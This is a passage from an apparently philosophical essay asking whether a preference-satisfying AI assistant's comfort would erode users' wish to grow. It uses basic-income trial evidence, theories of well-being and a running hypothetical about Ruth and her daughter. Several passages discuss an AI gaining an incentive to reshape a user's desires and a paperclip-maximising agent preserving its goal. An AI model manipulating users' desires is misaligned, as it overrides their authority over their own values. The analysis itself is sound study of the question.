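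Younger recipients did study more. *With Stronger Income Support, Young Adults Shifted Focus From Work to School*, an analysis of the same trial by the US think tank CBPP, found that recipients in their twenties worked 1.84 hours a week less than their peers and spent 1.08 hours more on higher education. Those in their thirties, if anything, spent slightly less time studying. The researchers compared many outcomes, so some of these differences could be due to chance, and the trial found no significant effect on how many people earned degrees.

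OpenResearch, which ran the trial, reports in *Key Findings* that recipients scored 2 per cent higher on survey questions about the importance of work. They did so despite working slightly less. OpenResearch thinks the money let people choose jobs that suited their goals and families. That can't be the whole explanation, because Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in job quality. Some recipients may just have wanted more time off.

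Valuing work is different from wishing to grow, since people also value work as a duty or as a way to support themselves. But in some of the interviews the two were closely linked. Kenzie, who was living with her parents and doing odd creative jobs when the trial began, used some of the money to take a class and qualify for an insurance licence. She found a job and credited her own hard work as well as the payments. OpenResearch suggests that successes like hers led people to value work more. If an assistant had done everything for Kenzie, she would not have had that success to credit to her own work.

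A German trial suggests the same. *Basic Income and Labor Supply* (Bernhard, Bohmann and colleagues, 2025) found that receiving €1,200 a month for three years did not affect whether people had a job, and that slightly more recipients enrolled in training or education. Susann Fiedler, one of the researchers, said they found "no evidence that people love doing nothing", according to CTV News' *A German experiment gave people a basic monthly income*. But only 122 people received the payments, according to DIW Berlin's *Basic Income Pilot Project*, so the trial could easily have missed a modest effect.

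Lottery winners may be a better comparison in one respect, because they can keep their money. Vivalt and colleagues report that two studies of winners found arguably smaller reductions in work than their own study did, and a third found a larger one, although the sums and the people were different. These studies mainly tracked jobs and earnings, which are weak evidence of whether someone has stopped wanting to improve. Early retirement is weak evidence for the same reason. Someone might retire at 55 to learn the cello, and so grow more while working less, or retire because of illness and do less of everything for reasons unrelated to comfort.

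Money is also a poor stand-in for Ruth's assistant, because a thousand dollars doesn't cook dinner, write an essay or make anyone's playing unnecessary. The recipients still had to find jobs and bring up children, and they knew when the payments would end. In the final year they did more to look for work, and the gap in employment seemed to narrow. Their ambitions had evidently survived two years of extra money, but they may have acted because they expected to need a wage, and an assistant that never leaves would remove that expectation.

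Extra comfort may not stay satisfying, either. Recipients reported greater well-being in the first year, but the difference had mostly gone by the second. If people get used to comfort, they may look for something more demanding, or they may just ask for more comfort. The adjustment that Liu and colleagues describe would make them more likely to ask for more comfort, because people who are used to ease find effort harder to bear.

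### How weak a premise will do

The claim that sustained comfort weakens most people's wish to grow lacks support. AI that gives people answers can briefly make them try less hard, at least on tasks they have little reason to care about. Evidence on the desire to make an effort is mixed, and no study has shown a fall in the wish to have that desire. In the drift example, Ruth's wish fell by 0.02 with each comfortable day, but no study supports that figure or any other.

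The objection holds even if the wish only shrinks until the assistant stops acting on it, and even if this happens only to some people. A minority of the Chinese students said AI had lowered their motivation, and six of the engineering students were working mainly for grades or other practical reasons. Some people like them would probably lose interest in improving after decades with an assistant that made improvement unnecessary. This is a guess based on first-order motivation, but a reasonable one. If it is right, the reply fails for those people, though it may still hold for others.

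The premise is also more plausible for some kinds of growth than for others. It is most likely to hold for skills that take years of dull practice and whose product an assistant can supply at once. Some of the programming students thought writing code mattered less now, but one added that solving problems mattered more, so his wish to grow had moved to another skill. The wish may last longer in pursuits that people value for their own sake, such as art or bringing up children. Ruth's cello playing partly fits both descriptions, and she could lose interest in it and take up something else without her general wish to grow weakening.

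The premise that sustained comfort weakens the wish to grow has the least evidence, and perhaps the strongest case, when applied across generations. Comfort would have to wear away Ruth's habits and memories of practice, which may slow the loss. Lena never acquired them, and if her friends all have assistants, she has few examples to copy. One argument against the premise is that people have an innate need for competence. Small children, for example, insist on doing things themselves even when a parent could do them faster. No cash trial or 15-minute experiment can show whether that insistence would last through a childhood with an assistant that was always faster, and grow into a wish to become better.

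## If the wish to grow has gone, has anything been lost?

Suppose comfort has removed Ruth's wish to learn, as predicted in the objection, and she doesn't mind. According to the objection's last premise, her preferences then give the assistant no reason to restore the wish. Even if that premise is true, it is a reason to worry only if Ruth is worse off without the wish.

Whether Ruth is worse off depends on what makes a life go well for the person living it. Parfit sorted theories of this into three kinds, and according to Heathwood's *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”*, this classification is now orthodox. Hedonists count only pleasure and pain. Desire theorists count how far people get what they want. Objective-list theorists think that goods such as knowledge and friendship benefit people whether or not they want them. The reply from higher-order desires fits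 best with a desire theory, because it implies that Ruth's growth matters only if she wants it.

### Nothing left to want

On the simplest desire theory, only present desires count. The contented Ruth wants dinner, a recording and some conversation, and she gets all three. She no longer wishes to grow, so on this theory she has lost nothing.

Even if desires are all that matter, being satisfied with a life doesn't make it the best one available. Heathwood discusses Parfit's example of someone who stays at home with *King Lear* instead of going to a party, and is glad all evening that he did. He may still have missed the better evening, because he might have been just as glad to be at the party. To compare the evenings, we have to ask what he would have wanted during each. A desire theorist could likewise say that Ruth has lost something if a life of practice would have satisfied her more.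 But by this standard, the better life is whichever one satisfies more of her desires, and that isn't always the life most people would choose.

*The Desire Machine* describes an operation that makes a person want everything that happens. The operation reverses Robert Nozick's experience machine, which simulates whatever people already want. Someone who has had the operation lives in the real world and need not be deceived. But since she approves of everything, she has no motive to change anything and sinks into lethargy. If a good life consists of satisfied desires, everyone should have the operation, yet most people would think it bad for them.

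The paper traces the problem to the lack of a good rule for judging changes of desire. If we judge a change by people's desires before it, almost every change is a mistake, because people who stop wanting something usually stop trying to get it. By this rule, children should never give up wanting to be astronauts. If we judge by their desires afterwards, every new desire passes the test, and the obvious way to choose between them is to prefer the one that is easier to satisfy. It would then be better to want to take up woodworking than to want to go to Mars, and best of all to want what has already happened. These two rules have the same weaknesses as initial reward and final reward, respectively.

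The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines a pill that would replace a person's attachments. He is married to Sam and devoted to his family, his friends, philosophy and mountain biking. The pill would make him want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television, and he would be more satisfied over his lifetime. *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* changes the example so that he would want only to read about science. He would still be abandoning Sam, so the problem isn't just the low quality of the new pleasures.

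According to the essay, Arneson would not be short-sighted to refuse the pill, as he would be to ignore next week's toothache. The toothache will come whether or not he thinks about it, but the new desires will exist only if he takes the pill. If he refuses, nobody's desires go unmet as a result.

Some changes of this kind are harmless, however. In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2018) offers a choice between taking a pill that makes you love lemon sorbet and then eating lemon sorbet, and taking a pill that makes you hate dark chocolate ice cream and then eating dark chocolate ice cream. The first option is plainly better, even though you would like the ice cream more than the sorbet after either pill. If Ruth had only come to like the dinners her assistant makes well, nobody should mind. Her wish to remain someone who cares about learning is more like Arneson's attachment to Sam,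 since in her first year she would have objected to exchanging it for something easier to satisfy.

### How a desire theorist might answer

A desire theorist could limit how desires may rationally change, for example by requiring each change to make a person's desires more coherent. A change might do this by removing conflicts between what she wants and what she wants to want. This rule would exclude the desire machine, because the new desires aren't a coherent extension of the old ones. But *The Desire Machine* objects that a person with no desires at all is perfectly coherent, and that the change from a five-year-old's desires to an adult's is too large for the rule to justify. Even if the rule forbids the operation, it doesn't show that life afterwards is worse.

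The proposal would do even less for Ruth, who changed one evening at a time. Her desire to practise conflicted with her desire to rest, and giving up the wish to grow removed that conflict, which was an improvement if coherence is the only standard.

*Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments* favours what it calls a preference-affecting view, on which satisfying the desires people have is valuable but creating new desires in order to satisfy them is not. Arneson's love of Sam then counts against the pill, and his future love of television doesn't count for it. In Ruth's first year, an assistant that followed this view would coach her, since the pleasure a contented Ruth would take in her dinners is no reason to make her contented. Once she has changed, her liking for dinner is an existing desire, and if only existing desires count, the assistant would order dinner.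 The view therefore gives the assistant a reason to prevent the loss of her wish to grow, but no reason to reverse that loss.

Parfit imagines that someone gives you an addictive drug and a lifetime's free supply. Each morning you strongly want an injection and get one, and the drug has no other effect. If we measure well-being by adding up satisfied desires, the drug benefits you, which seems absurd. Parfit suggests counting only global preferences, which are about one's life as a whole or a large part of it. Heathwood would instead exclude the craving because the addict isn't genuinely attracted to the injection. Neither restriction excludes Ruth's contentment, because she enjoys her evenings and by now also prefers a life made up of them.

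The answer that *The Desire Machine* prefers is that desires can be more or less fitting, much as fear fits a dangerous animal better than a harmless one. A satisfied desire benefits a person more if its object is more worth wanting. If all her desires are equally strong, her well-being is

W = Σ fᵢ, summed over her satisfied desires,

where fᵢ is how fitting desire i is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the contented Ruth satisfies ten desires with a fittingness of 0.5 each, while a life of learning would have satisfied only six, with a fittingness of 0.9 each. Contentment then scores 5 and learning 5.4, so she has lost something even though more of her desires are satisfied.

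The case against the machine is easier to make than the case against Ruth's evenings. The machine makes people want every injustice that occurs, whereas Ruth wants dinner and good music, which are sensible things to want. If her comfortable desires deserved 0.55 instead of 0.5, contentment would win. These numbers have to come from somewhere other than Ruth's desires, because they are used to judge those desires. The paper accepts that this means giving up pure subjectivism, the view that a person's own attitudes wholly determine what is good for her. It softens the concession by letting the standard vary between individuals, since it is fitting for a dog to want dog food but not for its owner to.

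A desire theorist could also accept the result and agree that the machine would be good for people. The theorist could argue that people recoil from it because they judge it by the desires it would remove. This position is consistent, and it makes the objection's last premise harmless, because if Ruth is no worse off without the wish, the assistant has no reason to restore it. But it wouldn't reassure the people the reply was meant to reassure, who feared that human development would stop. The defender would now be telling them that it may stop without anyone being worse off.

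### What Ruth used to want

If past desires still count, the assistant has a reason to act on Ruth's old wish even though she has lost it.

Parfit thinks this would prove too much. Many philosophers hold that self-interest should be neutral about time, so that a pain next year matters as much as an equal pain tomorrow. If we combine this neutrality with a desire theory, people should try to fulfil desires they no longer have and never will again. He finds this implausible, and concludes that a desire theorist should give up the neutrality. He also doubts that ignoring the past is irrational. In one of his cases, a patient wakes in hospital, unsure whether he had ten hours of agonising surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it later today. Most people in his place would hope they had already had the ten hours, because the pain would be over.

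But that example is about pain, and people may be glad a pain is over without thinking the same way about their commitments. As Heathwood explains, Parfit himself argued that desire theorists should accept that events after a person's death can benefit or harm her. If so, a desire can matter even when nobody has it any longer. It would then be odd for Ruth's wish to count if she died still wanting to play, but not if she lived on and grew comfortable.

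One could object that Ruth gave up her desires, whereas the dead never gave up theirs, but Pettigrew thinks this difference is unimportant. He treats a person as a group of her selves at different times. On this view, the Ruth of the first year never changed her mind. She stopped existing with her values intact, and a later Ruth took her place. Readers who think of a person as a single continuing individual will find this less convincing.

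Pettigrew argues against Richard Brandt, who thought it would be strange to decide what to do partly by what one wanted ten years ago. His main example is Blandine, who spent years wanting to be a musician and then lost the desire completely. She now wants to study physics, and on the same day a university and a band each offer her a place. Her earlier selves stayed at home to study while their friends went bowling, and she owes the university place partly to them. Pettigrew thinks she is permitted to give their love of music some weight, and may even be obliged to.

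The obligation arises only if the earlier selves made a sacrifice, and work done in the hope of a return is an investment instead. Most of Ruth's practice was an investment, because she did her scales to be able to play. If she also worked long hours so that she could later live however she chose, that would be closer to a sacrifice, and the contented Ruth now enjoys the result. But the obligation would be Ruth's, and an assistant that only satisfied her present preferences would act on it only if she wanted to meet it.

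An assistant could instead apply Pettigrew's method directly. Leaving uncertainty aside, the method gives each option a the score

Σ αᵢUᵢ(a),

where Uᵢ(a) is how self i values what happens if the person chooses option a, and the weights αᵢ add up to 1. Suppose the assistant must either coach Ruth from now on or keep her comfortable. In the earlier invented scores, eager Ruth gave coaching 5 and comfort 2, while contented Ruth gave them 1 and 10. Coaching would make the future Ruth eager again.

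| | Past Ruth | Present Ruth | Future Ruth | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.7 |
| Comfort | 2 | 10 | 10 | 7.3 |

If present and future Ruth have equal weight, coaching wins only when past Ruth has more than 70 per cent of the total. Equal weights for all three would be enough if coaching went so well that future Ruth valued it at 17. Otherwise her old wish counts but is outweighed. Its influence is also likely to shrink over time, because Pettigrew lets the weights depend partly on how closely two selves are connected through shared memories, beliefs and values. The further Ruth moves from what she used to care about, the less reason she has to give it weight.

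This method applies only if Ruth's values have really changed. Pettigrew compares Bill, a lifelong atheist who becomes frightened on his deathbed and wants a priest, with Brenda, who finds God in front of Michelangelo's *Pietà* and is fatally injured on the way home. Pettigrew thinks Bill still has his old values and is tempted to act against them, while Brenda has new ones. If Ruth is like Bill when she orders dinner, she still wishes to grow, and the assistant can serve that wish without appealing to her past wishes.

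### Judging each life by the person who leads it

Bykvist (2007), in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, rejects the search for one version of a person who can judge all her possible lives. He argues that each version should judge only the life she leads. Suppose Ruth is choosing between two lives, and her attitudes to them depend on which one she is leading. Positive numbers mean she favours a life, negative numbers mean she is against it, and zero means she is indifferent. This example applies the numbers from Bykvist's paper to Ruth's lives.

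| | Attitude to a life of comfort | Attitude to a life of learning |
|---|---|---|
| If she leads the life of comfort | 0 | −2 |
| If she leads the life of learning | 8 | 6 |

Bykvist concludes that the life of learning is better for her, although she prefers comfort whichever life she leads and many people would therefore conclude that comfort is better. He compares how she would feel about each life while living it. She would be indifferent to the life of comfort (0) and would favour the life of learning (6). What she would have thought of a life she never led is irrelevant, a point Bykvist (2006) also makes in *Prudence for changing selves* about what it is sensible to choose.

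So the assistant could have a reason to coach Ruth that has nothing to do with her past and that she doesn't recognise. If she were listless now and would love her life once she was playing again, returning to the cello would be better for her. But if she loves her evenings more than she would love practising, Bykvist's rule favours dinner over coaching.

The rule also seems to favour the desire machine, since nobody could be more pleased with her life than someone who wants everything that happens. Bykvist assumes that the attitudes he compares are already rational, autonomous and authentic, which might exclude attitudes produced by a surgeon. Frankfurt's and Christman's accounts of autonomy don't settle whether it would also exclude those produced by a few hundred dinners. Bykvist also assumes that a person's attitudes stay the same throughout each possible life. He says his theory doesn't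 deal with conflicts between what someone wants at different times, and Ruth has such a conflict.

### Choosing an experience that changes one's standards

All these methods require someone to know how Ruth would value a life she isn't living. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) questions whether people can know this about themselves. Her main example is having a child. Until people have one, they can't fully know what it will be like, and having one may change what they care about. Pettigrew, who spent more than ten years deciding whether to adopt, describes friends who came to value time with a new child more than time with the friends they used to see. He couldn't tell whether he would change the same way.

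Ruth had this problem when she first accepted the assistant, because she couldn't know what it would be like to stop caring about learning. She will have it again if the assistant offers her a year of lessons, because she remembers wanting to play but never became good enough to hear what she suspected she was missing in the cello suites.

The assistant might have records of thousands of similar people and tell Ruth that she has an 80 per cent chance of coming to love it. Pettigrew thinks people can handle this ignorance as they handle other uncertainty, by giving a probability to each way they might come to value the result. Paul objects that a choice based on how other people turned out isn't authentically one's own. She suggests choosing such experiences partly to discover what they are like and who one would become. This is a good reason for the eager Ruth to take lessons, but the contented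 Ruth has lost the wish to grow, which is very close to curiosity about who she might become.

### Goods that don't depend on wanting them

One can avoid these difficulties by saying that growth is good for people whatever they want. In *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, Rice (2013) says that the basic goods can include loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy, achievement and pleasure. On this view, these goods benefit people whatever their attitudes, so the contented Ruth is missing something if she achieves and learns nothing, even if she doesn't mind. Perfectionists, who think that living well consists of developing and using human abilities, can say this more directly.

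The list doesn't settle whether Ruth is worse off overall. She may have lost achievement but gained pleasure and more time with her daughter, and we would need to know how much each is worth. Nor does the list make the objection's last premise false, since she still has no preference for restoring the wish. But it does give the assistant a reason to restore it that doesn't depend on her preferences.

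This helps Ruth, but the reply from higher-order desires loses its main attraction, because someone would now have to write the list. Once growth is on the list, Ruth's wish to grow adds very little to the assistant's reason for encouraging her. The assistant would have a reason to encourage Omar too, despite his considered decision to stop striving. Bykvist makes a related point about theorists who define ideal desires as desires for whatever is objectively worth having. The desires then become "an idle wheel", because the theory already specifies what is good.

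Parfit suggested a compromise, now called the hybrid theory, on which people benefit most when they both have something worthwhile and want it. This respects Omar's decision better, since lessons he didn't want would do him little good. Unwanted lessons would do the contented Ruth little good either, but she would be better off if she both wanted to learn and did. The assistant would therefore have a reason to revive her wish before coaching her. A defender who accepts this keeps an important role for desire, but has agreed that some desires are worth having even for people who don't want them.

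### People who never had the wish

A theory that counts past desires gives the assistant no reason to coach Ruth's daughter Lena, who has been contented all her life. On the preference-affecting view that supported protecting Ruth in her first year, creating a wish to grow in Lena and then satisfying it would not count as a benefit. Creating her contented preferences didn't count as one either, but now that she has them, the assistant has a reason to satisfy them.

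Lena's parents might have reasoned that she would be glad they gave her an assistant. She probably is, but if they had brought her up to practise, she might have been glad of that instead. Pettigrew rejects this kind of reasoning because it relies on whether the contented Lena prefers her life to a life of learning. He thinks it matters more how much she values her life compared with how much a Lena who had learned would value hers.

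Bykvist makes the same comparison, which suits Lena better than her mother because Lena's attitudes might have stayed much the same throughout either life. If she is mildly pleased with her life but would have loved one spent learning, she has missed something, even though none of her past or present desires is frustrated. A desire theorist can say this without writing a list of goods. But the assistant would have to estimate the feelings of a Lena who never existed, and that Lena might love comfort more.

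For people born several generations later, even this comparison may be impossible. As Parfit pointed out, large social changes affect who has children together and when, and so which people are born. Without AI assistants, Lena's great-grandchildren would probably never have existed, in which case they can't be worse off than they would otherwise have been. One could still think that a world where people learn and achieve things is better than a world where they don't. But that is a judgement about the value of the two worlds, and it is even further from the defender's concern with satisfying people's preferences.

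If Lena has no wish to grow, other people's wishes for her might matter instead. In discussing infants, Yudkowsky would let the rest of humanity's wishes count, and Ruth in her first year would surely have wanted her daughter to love learning. Pettigrew thinks people who justly benefit from others' sacrifices should give some weight to what those others wanted. If earlier generations worked to give their descendants the freedom to choose how to live, and hoped they would use it to become wiser, Lena may owe that hope some consideration. But her obligation is weaker because she didn't ask for the benefit. And by the time she has children, there may be no parents left who want their children to grow in this way.

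## In what sense the reply undermines itself

If all four of the objection's premises are true, its conclusion follows, as long as comfort keeps weakening the wish to grow until the AI no longer acts on it. But "following the reply removes what the reply relies on" could mean several things. It might mean that the reply contradicts itself and so can't be true. It might mean causal self-defeat, where acting on the reply destroys a condition it needs. Or it might mean empty success, where the AI never frustrates anyone's wish to grow because nobody has that wish any longer.

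### Wanting to be badly off

Desire theories of well-being do face a real contradiction, which Skow (2009), in *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire*, shows with a numerical example. On the theory he considers, a person's well-being at a given moment is the total strength of the desires he has then that are satisfied, minus the total strength of those that aren't. Suppose a man wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, gets little of this, and scores −6 on these desires. He also wants, with a strength of 10, to be badly off, meaning that his total score is below zero. If this desire is satisfied, his total is 10 − 6 = 4, so he is well off and the desire is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, his total is −10 − 6 = −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

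One response is that nobody can want to be badly off, but Skow thinks it would be a strain to tell a self-loathing man in a bar that he doesn't really want this. Skow prefers to let satisfaction come in degrees, from −1 to 1. For example, under an invented rule, the man's wish to be badly off is satisfied to degree −w/20 when his welfare score is w. Then w = 10 × (−w/20) − 6, so his score is −4 and his wish is satisfied to degree 0.2. He is slightly badly off and his wish is slightly satisfied, which is not a contradiction. Heathwood, in *The Problem of Defective Desires*, also argues that the desire theory can survive this case.

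The reply from higher-order desires doesn't need this defence. The man's score and his wish depend on each other at the same moment, whereas tonight's dinner affects what Ruth wants tomorrow. In the example where she falls ill, her wish has a single strength each day and the assistant's choice follows from it, so the wish never has to be both above and below 0.50 on the same day. The reply can therefore be true of Ruth in her first year and false in her tenth without contradiction.

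The wish to grow comes closest to the paradox in someone who believes that people grow only by going without. Even she need not want to be badly off. She could instead want none of her first-order desires to be satisfied, which, as Skow points out, is a coherent desire. If Ruth had this desire, it would be odd but not contradictory for an assistant to serve it by refusing to order dinner.

### A policy that works against its purpose

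Causal self-defeat is a more serious charge. Parfit calls a theory indirectly self-defeating if trying to achieve the aims it gives people makes them achieve those aims less well. His example is Kate, a writer who believes only happiness is good for her. She finds her work rewarding because she wants her books to be good more than she wants to be happy. She sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed, but if she cared less about the books, the work would bore her and she would be less happy overall.

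Parfit doesn't think this refutes the theory that Kate should make her life go as well as possible. Under that theory, she should keep whichever motives work best, and those include her passion for good books, so she needn't think only of her happiness. In the same way, if Ruth would get more of what she wants over her lifetime from a strict music teacher than from an obliging assistant, developers who aim to satisfy her preferences should build the teacher.

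*On Indirectly Self-defeating Moral Theories* (2008) argues against Parfit's view that a moral theory can be indirectly self-defeating without being flawed. In *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism*, Dietz uses the idea that people who want only pleasure may get less of it to develop an objection to hedonism that also applies to desire theories.

Whether a policy defeats itself also depends on the period over which we judge it. Parfit says he is untidy. At any given moment, tidying up isn't worth the effort, but because he never does it, he achieves less at every later moment. Similarly, suppose a comfortable evening always satisfies Ruth 2 points more than practice would, but leaves her a little bored, which lowers her satisfaction by 1 point on each of the next three evenings. If we judge each evening alone, comfort is always the better choice. But if she always chooses it, from the fourth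 evening on she gains 2 points and loses 3, so she is 1 point less satisfied each evening than if she had always practised.

Parfit says that a theory on which people should pursue their present aims doesn't fail on its own terms in such cases, because it is meant to give the best results only at each moment. The same defence works for an assistant that goes by what Ruth wants tonight. An assistant that aims to satisfy her over her whole life doesn't need this defence, because it would foresee the boredom and coach her. But if losing the wish to grow leaves her easier to please, the far-sighted assistant may satisfy her more in total by letting the wish go, and so succeed by its own measure.

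So the policy of satisfying preferences need not defeat itself, even if all four premises are true. But the defender of the reply wants to reassure people who fear that human development will stop. Parfit allows that a theory about what is good for people might be true even if believing it did them harm. That doesn't help the defender, who is offering Ruth's wish as a safeguard, because a safeguard is a bad one if it weakens as people rely on it.

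### A promise with nobody left to keep it to

An AI would keep its promise never to frustrate anyone's wish to grow in a world where nobody had that wish, just as a school with no pupils has no failing pupils. On the simplest desire theory, nothing is wrong with such a world, because things go worse for people only when they want something that doesn't come about, as Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* (2014).

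One complication helps the defender somewhat. Skow notes that the simple theory can count a desire about the future as satisfied now. If he wants chocolate cake on his next birthday and will get it, he benefits today, even if he won't want the cake when it comes. By the same reasoning, if Ruth now wants to care about learning in ten years and won't, she is worse off today. The assistant can't avoid this loss by waiting for her to change.

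But it can shorten the time she spends with her wish frustrated. Suppose her wish to care about learning in ten years' time has a strength of 6 and her desire for comfort has a strength of 4. Each year of coaching scores 6 − 4 = 2. A year of comfort scores 4 − 6 = −2 while she still has the wish, and 4 once she has lost it.

| Plan | Total over ten years |
|---|---|
| Coaching throughout | 10 × 2 = 20 |
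| Comfort, with the wish gone after five years | 5 × (−2) + 5 × 4 = 10 |
| Comfort, with the wish gone after one year | 1 × (−2) + 9 × 4 = 34 |

Letting Ruth's wish fade scores better on this total the faster the wish would fade. An assistant that maximised the total would therefore coach her if the wish would take five years to fade, but let it go if it would fade within one.

In his 2004 Stanford lectures, Frankfurt holds that nothing is important to a person unless it bears on something she cares about. Vitamins were important to the ancient Greeks, who had never heard of them, because the Greeks cared about their health. Learning could likewise stay important to the contented Ruth if she needed it for something she still wanted, but her assistant already supplies most of the things she might need it for.

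### A wish that protects itself

The defender's best answer is that the wish to grow includes a wish to go on having it. Frankfurt draws a distinction in the same lectures that supports this. A person may want to flick away a crumb without minding in the least if the desire disappears. When people care about something, they also want to go on wanting it, at least until they have reached their goal. They feel it as a lapse if they neglect the desire, and they are inclined to refresh it if it starts to fade. If Ruth cares about learning in this sense, the defender can argue as follows:

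1. Ruth wants to grow, and wants to go on wanting to grow.
2. A preference-satisfying AI serves both of these wants.
3. Unlimited comfort would wear away her wish to grow.
4. The AI can foresee this, and can prevent it in ways she would accept.

Conclusion: an AI that serves Ruth's wants will protect her wish to grow while she still has it.

According to the argument, comfort weakens the wish to grow, but an AI that satisfies people's preferences would prevent this. The objection's last premise then poses no problem, because an AI that prevents the loss of the wish never has to restore it.

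People already try to protect their wishes like this. Parfit imagines a young Russian socialist in the nineteenth century who will inherit large estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants but knows his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. Ruth's assistant could hold her to her earlier wish in the same way.

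### Does Ruth have such a wish, and is it strong enough?

Nobody seems to have counted how many people who wish to grow also want that wish to last. Some may want to improve themselves only while they feel like it, as in Parfit's example of wanting to swim when the moon rises, but only if one still feels like it then. The defender can answer that a long project gives people a reason to protect the desire behind it, even if they have never thought about whether that desire will last. If Ruth wants to play the cello suites in ten years, for example, she has a reason to keep her interest from fading before then.

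Writers on AI make a similar argument. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It asks which goal would lead to more paperclips, and so keeps the one it has. *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* objects that an agent doesn't fail to take the means to its goals by abandoning one, because the abandoned goal is no longer one of its goals. If so, Ruth isn't being irrational when she loses interest in the cello. But the defender doesn't need her to be irrational, because while she still has the goal, keeping her interested helps achieve it, and that is enough reason for the assistant to act.

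This answer works better for the cello than for growth in general. A project gives the assistant a reason to preserve a desire only until the project is finished, and only if finishing it requires the desire. If a device could give Ruth the skill overnight, her goal of playing the suites would no longer give the assistant a reason to keep her interested. The defender also has to accept that this argument doesn't protect people who have neither a long project nor a wish to keep caring.

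Ruth's wish may also be too weak to outweigh her daily comforts. The defender can reply that she may have to give up much less to keep the wish alive than to fulfil it. In the invented sums for three hundred evenings, an evening of practice is worth 2 points less to Ruth than an evening of comfort, and remaining someone who cares about learning is worth 400. If one evening of practice a week is enough to keep the wish alive, she would practise on about 43 evenings and lose 86 points. That would be worthwhile even if the wish's value to her had shrunk to 100.

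Under this reply, the assistant would keep Ruth wanting to learn but leave her unable to play. With a weekly practice and comfort on the other evenings, her total is 814 for the evenings plus 400 for still caring, or 1,214. Practising every evening totals 1,200, even with the 500 points for being able to play. The protection wouldn't last either, because after 1,400 evenings, a little under four years, the weekly practice would have lowered her total for the evenings by the full 400 points. Like the penalty for becoming contented, the points for still caring are a fixed sum that is eventually outweighed. The protection would last only if Ruth valued each further year of caring and the assistant kept counting that value.

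### Can the protecting wish fade too?

If comfort can wear away Ruth's wish to grow, it can presumably also wear away her wish to keep that wish. The defender answers that this doesn't matter if the assistant acts on the second wish while it is still strong and stops both from fading.

Foresight alone isn't enough to protect Ruth. Carroll and colleagues showed that, with real-time reward, planning further ahead can increase the incentive to change someone. The assistant must both foresee the change and refuse to count Ruth's later contentment as a reason to cause it.

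The assistant must also know how strong a wish it is protecting. Suppose it tries each month to keep Ruth's wish as strong as it is then, but small mistakes weaken the wish by 2 per cent each time. After three years, the wish is at about 48 per cent of its original strength, though the assistant has never knowingly let it weaken. The assistant could avoid this by protecting the strength it recorded at the start, but that would risk lock-in.

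A critic can reply that if Ruth needs a wish to keep her wish to grow, she may need another to keep that one, and so on without end. The defender can stop the series with a single wish that covers itself, such as "I want to go on wanting to grow, and to go on having this wish too." Such self-reference can be harmless. Skow discusses a rough account on which a desire divides possible worlds into those the person wants and those she doesn't. On this account, nobody can desire that this very desire go unsatisfied, because no consistent division fits it. A consistent division does fit the desire that this very desire last, since it is satisfied in all and only the worlds where it lasts.

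That makes the wish coherent, but not permanent. Ruth might later lose the self-covering wish, all of it at once. Parfit describes a general who orders his troops to attack at dawn and to disregard any later order to the contrary. If he then orders them to retreat, they should retreat, despite his first order. Parfit adds that most people think someone of sound mind can likewise always release another person from a promise made to him. The Russian's wife might still refuse her middle-aged husband, but Parfit suggests she could do so because she sees her promise as made to the young man she married, whom her husband has replaced. However many levels Ruth's wish has, it can't settle whether the assistant should listen to her or to her replacement.

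### Whose wants count, and when

To save the reply, then, the defender has to add a rule about whose desires count and when. A modest rule would require the assistant to act on Ruth's wish about her future wants for as long as she has it. If going against that wish would create new wants in her, the assistant could not count satisfying them as a reason to go against it. A stronger rule would require the assistant to keep serving the wish after she has lost it, which requires a past desire to keep its authority.

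Parfit's discussion of an example from Thomas Nagel supports the modest rule. A young man values spontaneity, risk and strong emotions, but expects to value security, status and wealth in twenty years. If he had to give his future values the same weight as his present ones, he might have to avoid signing a petition that would embarrass him in middle age. Parfit thinks that giving them equal weight would treat his values as mere preferences, and that the young man should act on the values he now believes are better justified. On this view, Ruth's assistant needn't balance her present love of learning against a future love of comfort that she would now regard as a loss.

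The same principle makes the stronger rule harder to defend. In her tenth year, Ruth may believe that her evenings are well spent and that her old ambitions were a strain. If she should act on her current values, she has as much right to do so then as in her first year. So the modest rule protects her only if the assistant acts while she still has the wish to grow. If an illness or a mistake has already ended that wish, the assistant has no instruction to bring it back.

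Every preference-satisfying AI needs a rule for deciding which preferences to serve, so the defender can rely on one and still be talking about preference satisfaction. Ruth's preferences can't determine the rule, since the eager Ruth and the contented Ruth would choose differently, and counting their wants would require a rule for counting. Even "Serve whatever she wants tonight" is a rule that needs a defence. The original reply seemed to do without one only because it described what people want as if it stayed the same.

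Whether the added rule tacitly assumes that growth is valuable depends on whether the defender would apply it to other wishes. Suppose Omar, who gave up striving after two years' thought, wants to stay that way and fears that an ambitious friend will revive his vanity. If the assistant would protect his wish as carefully as Ruth's, the rule expresses a view about people's authority over what they become. That view is a value that preferences alone don't supply, but it doesn't imply that growth is better than contentment. If the assistant would protect only Ruth's wish, its developers have decided that growth is good, and the assistant protects her wish for that reason rather than because it is hers.

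The even-handed rule keeps more of the reply's appeal but guarantees less. If Lena wanted her contentment to last, the rule would require her assistant to protect it from anything that might make her want to learn.

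## Ways to let desires change without taking them over

An assistant that protected Lena's contentment from every outside influence would keep her desires from changing, which is a different mistake from rewriting Ruth's. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, treats the two mistakes as one problem. People's values can change legitimately or illegitimately, and AI systems should neither cause the illegitimate changes nor prevent the legitimate ones. Ruth's case is a hard test for any solution because her desires may have changed slowly without anybody deceiving her.

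### Judging how the change came about

Nora Ammann, a researcher on AI alignment, proposes judging a change in someone's values by how it happened. To decide whether the new values are better than the old ones, we need values to judge by, and those may be the ones that changed. Political philosophers have a similar idea of legitimacy, which depends on the procedures behind a government's power and not on whether people like its policies.

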